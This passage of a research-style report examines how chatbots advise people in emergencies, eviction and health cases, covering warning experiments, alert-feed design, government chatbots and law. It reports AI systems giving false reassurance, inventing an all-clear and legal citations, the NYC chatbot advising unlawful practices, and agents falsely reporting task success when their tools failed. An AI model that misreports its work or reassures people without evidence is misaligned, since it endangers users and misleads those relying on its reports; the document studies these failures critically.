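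If her opponent's allegations are true, she overrode her lawyer's advice and revived claims that the court had permanently dismissed. But she already wanted to challenge the settlement before she asked ChatGPT, and her question invited agreement, as the Swiss stroke patient's question invited reassurance. It wasn't an emergency, since the case had been closed for a year and she had time to consult another lawyer. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and cannot practise law (Mealey's, 2026). The case was still pending in October 2026.

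Courts have recorded many more cases of invented citations. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,199 cases in October 2026, according to Escher and colleagues. Some involve lawyers, but judges have also penalized people representing themselves. As with other incident records, the total doesn't measure how often this happens.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because a judge or an opponent can look them up. A tenant who believes a chatbot's wrong deadline may never file anything, and the court's record will show only that they didn't respond. The case of the Australian fireworks company that got a wrong email address from ChatGPT is closer to a legal emergency. That mistake is on record because the company asked for more time.

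### When the alternative is no advice

Dela Torre ignored a lawyer's advice, but most people facing eviction don't have a lawyer. US tenants have no guaranteed right to one, and *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) cites an estimate that as many as 90% go to court without one. Up to 75% of tenants lose. The Georgetown response argues that self-represented people who use chatbots are using the one resource they can afford. For them, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and whatever help they would otherwise have had.

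Whether a chatbot helps tenants depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 tenants would miss the deadline to respond if they had no help. A chatbot gets 25 of those 40 to respond in time, but gives a wrong date to five of the other 60, who then miss the deadline. Missed deadlines fall from 40 to 20, so the tenants are better off as a group, although those five are worse off. If a lawyer would have got all 100 to respond in time, the chatbot does much worse by comparison. No study has measured the real numbers.

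Among self-represented federal cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If AI brought in the extra cases, it helped more people reach a settlement, but there were also two or three extra dismissals for each extra settlement. The share of cases ending in a loss or dismissal changed little, from about 79% before ChatGPT to 76% afterwards, so the new cases don't seem to be much weaker than the old ones.

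Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. Their source, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), also found that complaints flagged as AI-written came disproportionately from first-time filers. These filers might have done worse anyway, so their worse outcomes don't show that AI harmed their cases.

Some people use a chatbot so that they can afford a lawyer. In Vermont, self-represented federal cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024, mostly because immigrants were asking the court to order the government to decide their delayed applications. Shah and Levy quote an online guide whose writer used Microsoft Copilot to draft the papers, then paid a lawyer $150 to review them because AI alone "wasn't enough". That works for an application delayed for two years, but someone arrested at midnight may not have time for a lawyer's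 review.

People without a lawyer may still get advice. Many federal courts run self-help centres that explain procedure, and an eviction notice may state the deadline for responding. A fair test would offer a chatbot to some tenants who have just received a notice and the court's help to others, then count how many in each group responded on time.

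## Changes to the chatbot that have been tested

Developers can change the warnings a chatbot displays, the voice it uses, when it refers people to someone else and whether it receives live alerts. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly on routine health questions, so applying the results to an evacuation or a stroke takes some inference.

### Warnings about mistakes

Many chatbots display a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. The study randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups, one of which saw only the short notice. The other four first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a health conversation that had gone wrong. The risks were general for some groups and specific to health for others. Two of the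 four also learned how language models produce their answers. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations about health and rated how much they trusted such tools.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the short notice and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

The experiment can't show whether people made better decisions, because nobody had to accept or reject a particular answer. Participants did rate their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health. Their ratings averaged 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their comments, many said they would check important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how.

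Some evidence suggests that the cards did more than lower trust uniformly. Among people who saw only the short notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards brought the trust of less-informed participants closer to that of better-informed ones. They also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but not for companionship, so people adjusted somewhat to the topic. In an emergency, people would also need to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same topic, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

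Reducing trust in a chatbot's right and wrong answers alike can do more harm than good. Suppose 100 people would follow a chatbot's answer about an evacuation, and the answer is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. If a warning makes one in ten people in each group ignore the answer, eight lose good advice and two avoid bad advice. The warning is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

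The cards also take time that someone in an emergency doesn't have. A developer could show them when people first sign up, but Zhou and colleagues measured trust in the same session, so the effect may have faded by the time a fire starts. In reviewing other measures, they note that explaining an AI's answer tends to increase reliance without helping people spot errors. Withholding the direct answer can reduce over-reliance, but that would be hard to justify when people need to be told to leave immediately.

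### Whose voice the chatbot uses

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested whether the apparent source of advice affects people's ability to spot mistakes. In August 2024 they showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, pictures of WhatsApp conversations with four imaginary chatbots. One spoke as the health department, one told stories about a fellow health worker, one cited what most local health workers did, and one was a neutral robot.

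Each worker read four replies and decided whether she would follow the advice. About half the replies were wrong. The researchers measured calibrated trust as the percentage of right advice that workers followed minus the percentage of wrong advice they followed. A perfect score is 100, and zero means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The table combines the results for routine questions and harder ones, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth.

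| Voice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust | Times preferred, of 61 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 | 82 | 11 |
| Neutral robot | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 | 29 | 22 |
| What most local health workers do | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 10 | 36 |
| A fellow health worker's story | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 | −9 | 53 |

The workers liked the fellow health worker's voice best and the department's least, but they were far better at rejecting wrong advice when it came in the department's voice. Several said that its formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. In the fellow health worker's voice, a colleague's experience seemed like evidence in itself.

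This doesn't justify making a chatbot imitate a county emergency office. The health workers already knew the department's guidelines, so they could notice when advice presented as the department's contradicted those guidelines. A resident facing a first evacuation has no such training, and an official voice might make a wrong answer more convincing. That would fit the Florida hurricane experiment, in which people found a formal chatbot more credible. It would be safer to name an authority only when the text comes from it, and to link to the original.

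The official voice also has drawbacks. One worker complained that it felt like the chatbot "was checking me instead of helping me", and others were more willing to raise embarrassing subjects with the friendly version. If people dislike the safer chatbot, they may take their questions to another one. The sample was small, and the workers saw single replies rather than live conversations.

### Preparing people to talk to a professional

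Another approach is to help people prepare to see a professional. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that asks about the reason for the visit, explains what is likely to happen, answers general questions and suggests topics to raise. It then produces a summary the patient can take along. A comparison chatbot used the same Gemini model without this structure.

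After the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the comparison group. They were also more confident about what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%). Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated both versions similarly high for medical safety.

These results come from a small part of the original sample. The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted. About 42% of those conversations ended before the preparation was complete, and the clinicians reviewed only the completed ones. Participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings, so feeling well prepared is a poor guide to the quality of the preparation.

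There is very little evidence about what happened at the visits. Only 59 people reported seeing a clinician within two weeks. Of these, 71.7% in the structured group and 69.2% in the comparison group raised the topics they had prepared. The trial didn't measure whether patients followed their doctors' advice, the outcome most relevant to official authority.

Even a chatbot designed to support doctors can influence the consultation. The structured version is instructed to encourage users to ask about alternatives to proposed tests and treatments, such as trying lifestyle changes before medication. That may be good advice, but it could also shift treatment in one direction, as the chatbot in the Sichuan hospital experiment did.

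Most of the visits were for specialist appointments, annual check-ups and long-term conditions, so the trial provides little evidence about emergencies. A similar design might help someone on hold for a nurse line write down when their symptoms began and what medicines they take. Someone who needs an ambulance should call first, because the dispatcher will ask the necessary questions.

### Emergency numbers and crisis banners

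A developer can also add escalation, which means the software displays an emergency number or a link to a live warning page when it detects certain dangers. The number or link comes from a fixed list, so the chatbot can't invent it, but it appears only if the software recognizes the danger.

Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations on its Claude website for signs of suicide risk. When it finds them, the site displays a banner with a helpline from a checked list covering more than 170 countries. ChatGPT also displays local crisis resources, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Detection is the weak point, as the unreliable crisis banners in the ChatGPT Health test showed.

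A fixed list also helps prevent a chatbot from giving the wrong country's number, as one did in the Oxford trial. There appears to be no published measure of how often this happens. The software could choose the number from the phone's location, but it would have to ask where the emergency is if the user might be somewhere else, as when a woman in London reports that her mother has collapsed in Sydney.

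### What developers publish about emergencies

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version instructs them to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, but without being "prescriptive about the solution". In its example of a good answer about a strong smell of gas, the chatbot suggests that the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and then contacting the emergency services or the gas company.

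That wording is too weak when people clearly should leave. Research on warnings supports telling people exactly what to do and by when. OpenAI's example about a stranger lingering outside someone's home is more direct, and its first step is to call the emergency services. It also rules out a reply in which the chatbot claims to be contacting the police itself, a claim that could stop a frightened person from making the call.

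The sample replies about suicide give the US crisis number, 988, and advise people outside the US to check with their local health services. A banner with the right local number would save those people the search.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when there is a risk to life, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness*.

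Test results are more useful than policies, which describe what developers intend. Developers publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. Another company's app built on the same model wouldn't automatically get those instructions, so a good result on one site doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic also found that some replies about reducing harm from a later model, Claude Opus 5, were too long, which could make it harder for a person to find the one instruction they need.

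OpenAI's health tests check, among other things, whether a chatbot sends people to medical care when appropriate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. OpenAI said a newer model missed fewer important warning signs than earlier ones, but outsiders couldn't review the results, according to Dataconomy. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its health scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the tests wrongly. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the mistake is a good reason to let outsiders repeat such tests. None of these tests measured how a chatbot responds during an evacuation order.

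### Reading an alert feed

During a disaster, the most useful change is to give the chatbot live alerts. In the weather replay described earlier, doing so eliminated false reassurance. Whoever supplies the feed, the software has to handle it carefully:

1. Find the user's location. An alert can cover one side of a street and not the other, so a city name may not be enough. The cost is that people have to share where they are.
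2. Check the feed again for every new question. Someone who asked about the Berkeley tsunami warning at 11:50 and returned at noon would otherwise have received advice based on a warning that ended at 11:54.
3. Discard tests. In the Common Alerting Protocol, each alert has a status, and only those marked "Actual" are real. Fadurudeen found that his own assistant didn't check this, so it could have shown users a test as a real warning.
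4. Apply updates and cancellations. These messages list the earlier alerts they replace or cancel, so the software can remove the right ones. It should announce a cancellation only if the authority has issued one, a rule that would have blocked Grok's invented all-clear for Hawaii.
5. Show when the authority issued the alert and when it expires. The expiry time usually applies to the message, not the danger, because the authority may replace it with a new one. An expired alert is therefore a reason to check again, not to announce that it is safe.
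6. Include the official instructions. Fadurudeen's assistant received only headlines and a few details, such as the affected area, so it had to write its own advice about what to do.

The software also has to distinguish between finding no alerts and failing to check for them. The model may receive an empty list in both cases, but it should answer differently in each.

| Result of the check | What the answer should contain |
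|---|---|
| An alert covers the user's location | The official instruction, who issued it, the issue and expiry times, and a link |
| The feed worked but had no alert for that location | "No official alert found", the source and the time of the check |
| The feed failed or doesn't cover that location | "Official alerts could not be checked", with a link or phone number for the authority and no reassurance |

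Telling a model in advance to admit that it can't see alerts didn't help in the weather replay. Fadurudeen contrasts this with a test of AI agents whose tools sometimes failed. Without special instructions, the agents falsely reported success 22.8% of the time. Telling them to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and making them tie their claims to structured evidence cut it to 0.8%. One difference is that those agents received some sign of the failure, while Fadurudeen's model never received the alert.

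A developer could therefore have the software detect a failed check and display a fixed notice above the model's answer. The same approach would help if the model failed. Fadurudeen's full assistant returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because its answers exceeded a length limit. Users would still have seen the official alert in those cases if the software had displayed it separately.

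### Two answers to "Is it safe to stay?"

Suppose a wildfire is burning behind a ridge in an invented place, Marlow County. At 2:50 p.m. the county orders everyone in Zone 4 to leave. At 3:20 p.m. a resident of Zone 4 asks a chatbot, "Is it safe to stay?" A bad answer would be:

> Conditions near you look calm, with clear skies and a light breeze. There is no immediate threat, but it's always wise to keep a bag packed and follow the local news.

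A good answer would be:

> No. Marlow County has ordered everyone in Zone 4, which includes your address, to leave now because of a wildfire. The county says to drive south on Mill Road. It issued the order at 2:50 p.m., and the current message expires at 6:00 p.m. unless the county extends or cancels it. I last checked at 3:20 p.m. Open the county's live map for changes. If you can't leave without help, call 911.

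The bad answer may describe the weather accurately, which makes its false reassurance harder to notice. The good answer begins with the decision the resident has to make and gives the county's instructions without adding the chatbot's own estimate of the danger. It also gives the resident a way to check the order. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people given an answer like this leave sooner.

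### Too few referrals or too many

One participant in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues wanted every example conversation to produce a warning to consult a doctor. Warning every time would cover every emergency but be little help to people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment. It could also make the important warnings easier to ignore.

Suppose 1,000 people mention chest pain to a chatbot and 50 of them need an ambulance. One version advises everyone to call an ambulance, while a more selective version gives that advice to 45 of the 50. If 80% of people follow the selective version's advice, 36 of those who need an ambulance will call one. The version that always advises calling gets more of them to call only if more than 72% of people follow its advice. If so many warnings reduced compliance to 60%, 30 people who needed an ambulance would call one, along with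 570 who didn't.

It isn't clear that people would lose trust so quickly, because the evidence on false alarms in weather warnings is mixed. Developers can also reduce the problem by separating information from advice. A chatbot can show a link to the county's warning page under every answer about a storm without telling anyone to go to a shelter. Telling everyone with a headache to go to hospital, by contrast, would fill emergency rooms.

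OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates when a chatbot should interrupt with the example of a user on a video call who walks away from a lit stove. The chatbot should stay silent unless black smoke rises from the pan. In a disaster, an official alert can serve as that signal, so a chatbot with a working alert feed can stay quiet on most days and still give a clear instruction when one is needed. There is no such signal when someone at home types about chest pain. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, it missed some emergencies and made some needless referrals, so making it more cautious across the board would reduce the first error but increase the second.

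## Public policy and the authorities' own use of chatbots

Even a chatbot with a working alert feed can only pass on what the authorities have published. Some authorities now run their own chatbots, and others use AI to write their warnings. Early agency chatbots have often given outdated answers or none at all, although an agency's own chatbot should be the most likely to agree with the agency.

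### Ask CAL FIRE

In May 2025 the California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (CAL FIRE), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, added a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE to its website. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), the chatbot would offer "near-real-time emergency information". It drew its answers from the agency's main website and its site on preparing for fires.

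About a month later, reporters from The Markup asked the chatbot whether the Ranch Fire, which covered 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County, was contained. It replied that the fire was 50% contained as of 10 June. That figure was six days old, and firefighters had since contained 85% of the fire. The reply did include the date, and because the fire was shrinking, the error was on the side of caution. If the fire had been growing, a six-day-old figure could have given false reassurance.

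Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Asking "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of supplies, but asking about a "go bag" produced only a link or a reply that the chatbot wasn't sure. The chatbot couldn't provide evacuation orders. When the reporters asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly answered law enforcement and sometimes replied that it didn't know.

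Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect answers about evacuations and asked them to "be patient". He and a team of about four had tested the chatbot before its launch with questions they expected the public to ask. Staff were now reviewing real questions to improve it. Two academics told The Markup that this work should come earlier. Daniel Ho of Stanford recommended setting the standards a chatbot must meet before choosing a supplier, ideally with an independent body writing them. Mila Gascó-Hernandez of the University at Albany recommended letting members of the public try it before launch. Outsiders would probably have found the "go bag" problem quickly, because they don't all use the agency's vocabulary.

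Sanchez also suggested that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer, "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident." That answer would be safe only if the chatbot had just checked a complete, live list of orders.

CAL FIRE has since become more careful about what it promises. By August 2026, it was promoting the chatbot on Instagram for fire safety and active incidents, but directing people to their sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders. In September, it displayed evacuation orders and warnings as a layer on its home-page map. *AwareCA app* (Lee, 2026) describes a free app, launched on 1 October, that shows orders, warnings and shelters on one map and sends alerts for places the user has chosen. The app's developer warns that it doesn't replace official alerts. CAL FIRE planned to keep the chatbot until at least 2027,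 and nobody appears to have published a new test of it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, had argued for something like the map and the app. Its article *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* recommends automatic updates from fire crews, direct connections to counties' evacuation systems and a fixed page of approved answers about supplies. It blames the chatbot on the governor's 2023 order telling state agencies to consider generative AI, but CAL FIRE told The Markup that the project was independent of that order. The article's main point doesn't depend on who started the project. An evacuation order is short and exact, and a database can display it without a language model rewording it. The chatbot works in 70 languages, though, which is a real advantage, and R Street doesn't explain how its alternatives would match that.

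### Chatbots run by cities

New York City launched a pilot chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. The Mayor's Office announced it in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). Reporters tested the chatbot the following year. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, which city law forbids.

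Kevin Kim, New York City's small-business commissioner, had told a panel that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city nevertheless kept the malfunctioning chatbot online, adding a warning not to use its answers as legal advice. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

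The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* had already found that the office's figures overstated how well the chatbot performed. The report covers July and August 2025, when people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers.

| | Technology office's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of rated responses (50 of 70) |
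| Accuracy | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August, counting every question asked |

Neither feedback figure is a good measure of how often the chatbot was wrong. The office counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only about 3% of questions, and annoyed users may be the most likely to leave a rating. A person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, so feedback would miss the most dangerous errors in an emergency.

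The auditors also found that the chatbot refused to answer a question about business waste, then answered in detail when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the reply. The auditors note that such problems may particularly affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

New York has since put AI search in the app for 311, its line for non-emergency city services. In *The 311 app has AI now*, Donnelly (2026) describes trying to report a sewer backup, which firefighters had blamed for a foul smell in his building after ruling out a gas leak. He opened the app, saw no option but the AI search, typed "sewer backup" and didn't get the right answer. His experience illustrates the risk of making AI the first step in reaching an authority, though one search can't establish a failure rate.

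Other governments are expanding their use of chatbots. California launched a general assistant for state services in September 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *California launches 'Ask CA' AI tool to help residents access government services*). Some cities are connecting their assistants to digital maps (Quinlan, 2026, *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*). During the tsunami warning, Berkeley residents were asking whether their own street was in the zone. An assistant connected to a map could help answer that, though its answer would still depend on the accuracy of the city's map.

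University researchers in Austin have used a city grant to develop a chatbot for emergency messages in several languages. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, they surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean, then ran emergency-preparedness advertisements on Facebook in February 2025, some written by people and some by AI.

The AI-written advertisements caused more concern than the human-written ones, which made people feel safer. The researcher Lucy Atkinson argues that some concern is useful, because people who feel safe may not prepare. People also often found the AI's messages more credible. But the researchers measured reactions such as clicks, comments and likes, so the results don't show whether anyone prepared for a freeze or left home when told to.

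Translation was a recurring problem. The researchers translated messages into English and back, and the AI handled regional varieties and words with no English equivalent poorly. In an evacuation order, such a mistake could send people the wrong way. The team hoped to finish the chatbot by the end of 2025, and its use depended on the city's approval.

### Warnings written with AI

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten Alabama. Bittle learned of this from Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama, who had heard about it from a meteorologist. Myers said that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The account doesn't show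 whether anyone acted on the graphic.

An error like this is harder to catch than one in a private chatbot conversation because people receive it as official guidance. A resident who checks ChatGPT's answer against the county's page would find the same error there.

Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but experts believe its use is already widespread. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) gathered the views of 49 people from 37 organizations. Some used chatbots through personal accounts. Others worried that inexperienced colleagues would miss a chatbot's mistakes. If staff use AI despite a ban, their agency is unlikely to have a procedure for checking the results.

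Officials have understandable reasons to want help. More than half of local emergency agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. In Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*, one official describes the pressure to word an alert correctly and send it quickly, and recalls seeing people "freeze". A program that produces a first draft in seconds could help officials start writing.

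AI could also make warnings clearer. In *Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings*, the consultancy Guidehouse describes a test from its own work. Researchers instructed a model to include the five things the National Academies recommend for warnings, such as the hazard and what to do about it. They also set length limits, such as 90 or 360 characters for a phone alert.

Suppose an official in Marlow County, the invented county from the previous section, types "Evac order Zone 4, fire, see website". A model might turn this into:

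> Marlow County Sheriff: A wildfire is moving toward Zone 4. Leave now. Drive south on Mill Road. If you can't leave without help, call 911.

This draft is much easier to act on and fits within 360 characters. But the official never mentioned Mill Road. If the model added that route itself, the alert could send people towards the fire. The official therefore has to check every fact in the draft, and an invented one can be easier to miss when the writing is clear.

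Greenberg and Anderson recommend that people review AI's work and remain accountable for decisions based on it. One city they describe is building software that would send notifications automatically, but only after a person approves them. This safeguard is sensible, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that a tired official may approve a wrong draft without checking it properly.

It is also unclear how the public would react to mistakes by AI. *To run or not to run* proposes an experiment in which 420 people would see a hurricane alert from either an AI or a human, with or without a mistake. The experiment would measure trust and willingness to follow the advice, so it could show whether people forgive an agency's software less readily than its staff.

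### Open feeds, fast corrections and public advice

Alert feeds already exist, so the next step would be for authorities to make agreements with AI companies to use them. A useful agreement would cover how quickly a chatbot must pick up a new alert or cancellation, whether it must show the official wording, and whom the authority can call when an answer is wrong. Local evacuation orders may need extra work because a company would have to connect to many separate county systems. Without an agreement, companies can decide whether to show official alerts and how prominently.

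Authorities also need a way to correct false answers quickly. Beaty proposes a "crisis mode" for social media that would put official alerts at the top of relevant searches and slow the spread of unverified posts. Platforms would also notify people who had seen a false post. The European Union's Digital Services Act already has a crisis mechanism for very large platforms and search engines, and Beaty wants other countries to adopt the idea.

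The proposal to notify people could be particularly useful for chatbots. If a chatbot gave users a false cancellation of a warning in private conversations, as Grok did publicly for Hawaii, only the company could find those users and send each of them a correction, although it would have to search their conversations. Beaty also wants authorities to announce the all-clear as deliberately as the warning, which would leave less room for false cancellations. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't report a test of these measures together.

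The Markle Foundation set up AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE), a major American initiative that focuses on helping agencies adopt AI. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) describes its plans. For the initiative, the research organization RAND counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies. Many were not designed for emergency management. Some need a constant internet connection, which a disaster can cut, and suppliers may not offer technical help around the clock.

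AIDE plans six actions:

- A summit in Austin in September 2026.
- Short courses on using AI and checking its output.
- A playbook that takes agencies through seven stages of adoption.
- Pilots with a small group of agencies.
- Research on where AI helps and where people must review its work.
- A permanent alliance of agencies, companies, researchers and community groups.

The courses and pilots could prevent mistakes like the hurricane graphic. The pilots are the most promising because AIDE intends to publish what goes wrong as well as what works. But all six actions are about how agencies and their partners use AI, so they would do little for a resident who asks ChatGPT whether to leave home, except by improving the official information that ChatGPT might find.

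Authorities and newspapers can also advise people how to check chatbot answers. The Macon Melody's *Artificial intelligence* tells readers not to rely on ChatGPT or Gemini for emergency updates because AI models have no live weather feeds. The advice is sound, but the reason no longer always holds because some products can now get live alerts. A more durable rule would be to open the official alert page before acting on a chatbot's answer. If there is no time for that, people should follow the official instruction they already have or call the emergency number. Agencies could teach this before fire or storm season, when people have time to save the right page and number.

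### The law as it stands

No law described here requires a general chatbot to show an active evacuation order. The closest rules concern medical advice and emergency services.

California's AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers and operators of AI systems from using titles, words or phrases that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. State licensing boards can enforce it. The law could stop a chatbot from calling itself "Dr. Smith", but a chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI could still wrongly tell someone with chest pain to stay at home.

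The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to assess emergency calls, dispatch ambulances, police or firefighters, or triage emergency patients. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, among other duties. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

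Whether a system falls within the Act's emergency category depends on its intended purpose. An assistant that a hospital uses to rank emergency patients would fall within it. A general chatbot that someone asks about their symptoms might not, even though its answer could have the same effect on whether that person gets help in time.

Medical-device law has a similar gap. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions, but the exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. Makers of consumer chatbots therefore have a strong reason to describe them as sources of general health information. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators can also consider how a company promotes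 a product, but the fact that people ask a chatbot for diagnoses doesn't by itself prove that its maker intended that use. EU device law also relies on intended purpose.

State governments are now testing older laws in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. If the states win, companies may have to change their safeguards or their marketing. But lawsuits come after the harm and are a slow way to correct a chatbot's answers about a fire.

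### When official guidance is late or wrong

These measures could backfire if they made official guidance impossible to question. During the January 2025 Los Angeles fires, eastern Altadena received an evacuation order at about 7:30 p.m. Western Altadena didn't receive one until about 3:25 a.m., hours after the first reports of burning houses there. Nearly all the people killed by the Eaton fire were in western Altadena. A chatbot that treated the absence of an order as proof of safety would have compounded the county's dangerous mistake by telling residents there that they were safe.

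Authorities can also warn of dangers that don't exist. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile, adding that it was not a drill. The agency posted a correction on Twitter at 8:20 but didn't send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert. Between the two corrections, a chatbot that read only phone alerts would have repeated a warning that the agency had already withdrawn on Twitter. Federal investigators later found that the agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

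Repeated false alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, although she knew this was "probably not the right decision". A chatbot would be an obvious place to check.

The objection is serious, but the same failures are also reasons to improve official guidance. An earlier order would have helped everyone in western Altadena, including people who would never have asked a chatbot, and a faster correction would have helped everyone in Hawaii. Such improvements would also make chatbots safer by giving them better information to pass on.

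### Adding context without overruling the order

An assistant doesn't have to choose between repeating an authority and contradicting it. It can report the official instruction first, then add relevant facts and their sources. In western Altadena at midnight, a good answer might have been:

> I found no evacuation order for your address. That does not mean you are safe. There are reports of houses burning in western Altadena, and the county has ordered people in eastern Altadena to leave. Get ready now, and leave if you see fire or feel unsafe. If you are trapped, call 911.

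In Hawaii at 8:25 a.m., the assistant could have reported both the phone alert and the agency's denial, with their times. It could have suggested staying sheltered while checking for confirmation. It would not have needed to make its own forecast in either case.

An experimental system called Climate RADAR tries to turn warnings into personal advice. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes how it calculates a risk score for each area:

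*Risk = αH + βE + γV + δS*

*H* is the hazard, *E* is how exposed people are to it, *V* is how vulnerable they are and *S* represents social and behavioural signals. The Greek letters are weights estimated partly from past disasters. A language model uses the result to write recommendations, and a human reviews them when the system's confidence is too low.

In a simulation of ordinary alerts, only 42% of people took the recommended action within 20 minutes. In a study of 52 people, those who received advice from Climate RADAR reported less mental strain than those who received generic alerts (41.2 versus 58.7 on a standard scale). Lim also reports that more people took protective action with Climate RADAR.

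These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The ordinary alert in the simulation was "Flood risk in your area", which doesn't tell people what to do or by when. A well-written official alert might have worked just as well. Lim also designed the system he was evaluating. Because the system calculates its own risk score, its assessment could differ from the authority's, and the human reviewer would need a clear rule for those cases.

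One such rule would set a lower bar for advising more precaution than for advising less. Climate RADAR takes a similar approach by treating missed dangers as worse than false alarms. If the chance of danger is *p*, leaving is the better choice when:

*p* × harm from staying in danger > (1 − *p*) × harm from leaving needlessly

Suppose that staying in danger is 19 times as harmful as leaving needlessly. Leaving is then better whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. How strong a chatbot's evidence must be depends on whether there is already an order:

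- With no order, suppose the chance of danger starts at 1%. The evidence must be about five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't before the chatbot should suggest leaving.
- With an order, suppose the chance of danger starts at 60%. The evidence must be about 28 times as likely if the home is safe as if it isn't before the chatbot could reasonably suggest staying.

Several independent reports of houses burning nearby might meet the first standard, but clear skies outside the window would fall far short of the second. These numbers are invented, but the difference follows from two realistic assumptions: staying in danger is much worse than leaving needlessly, and an order usually means there is some reason to worry.

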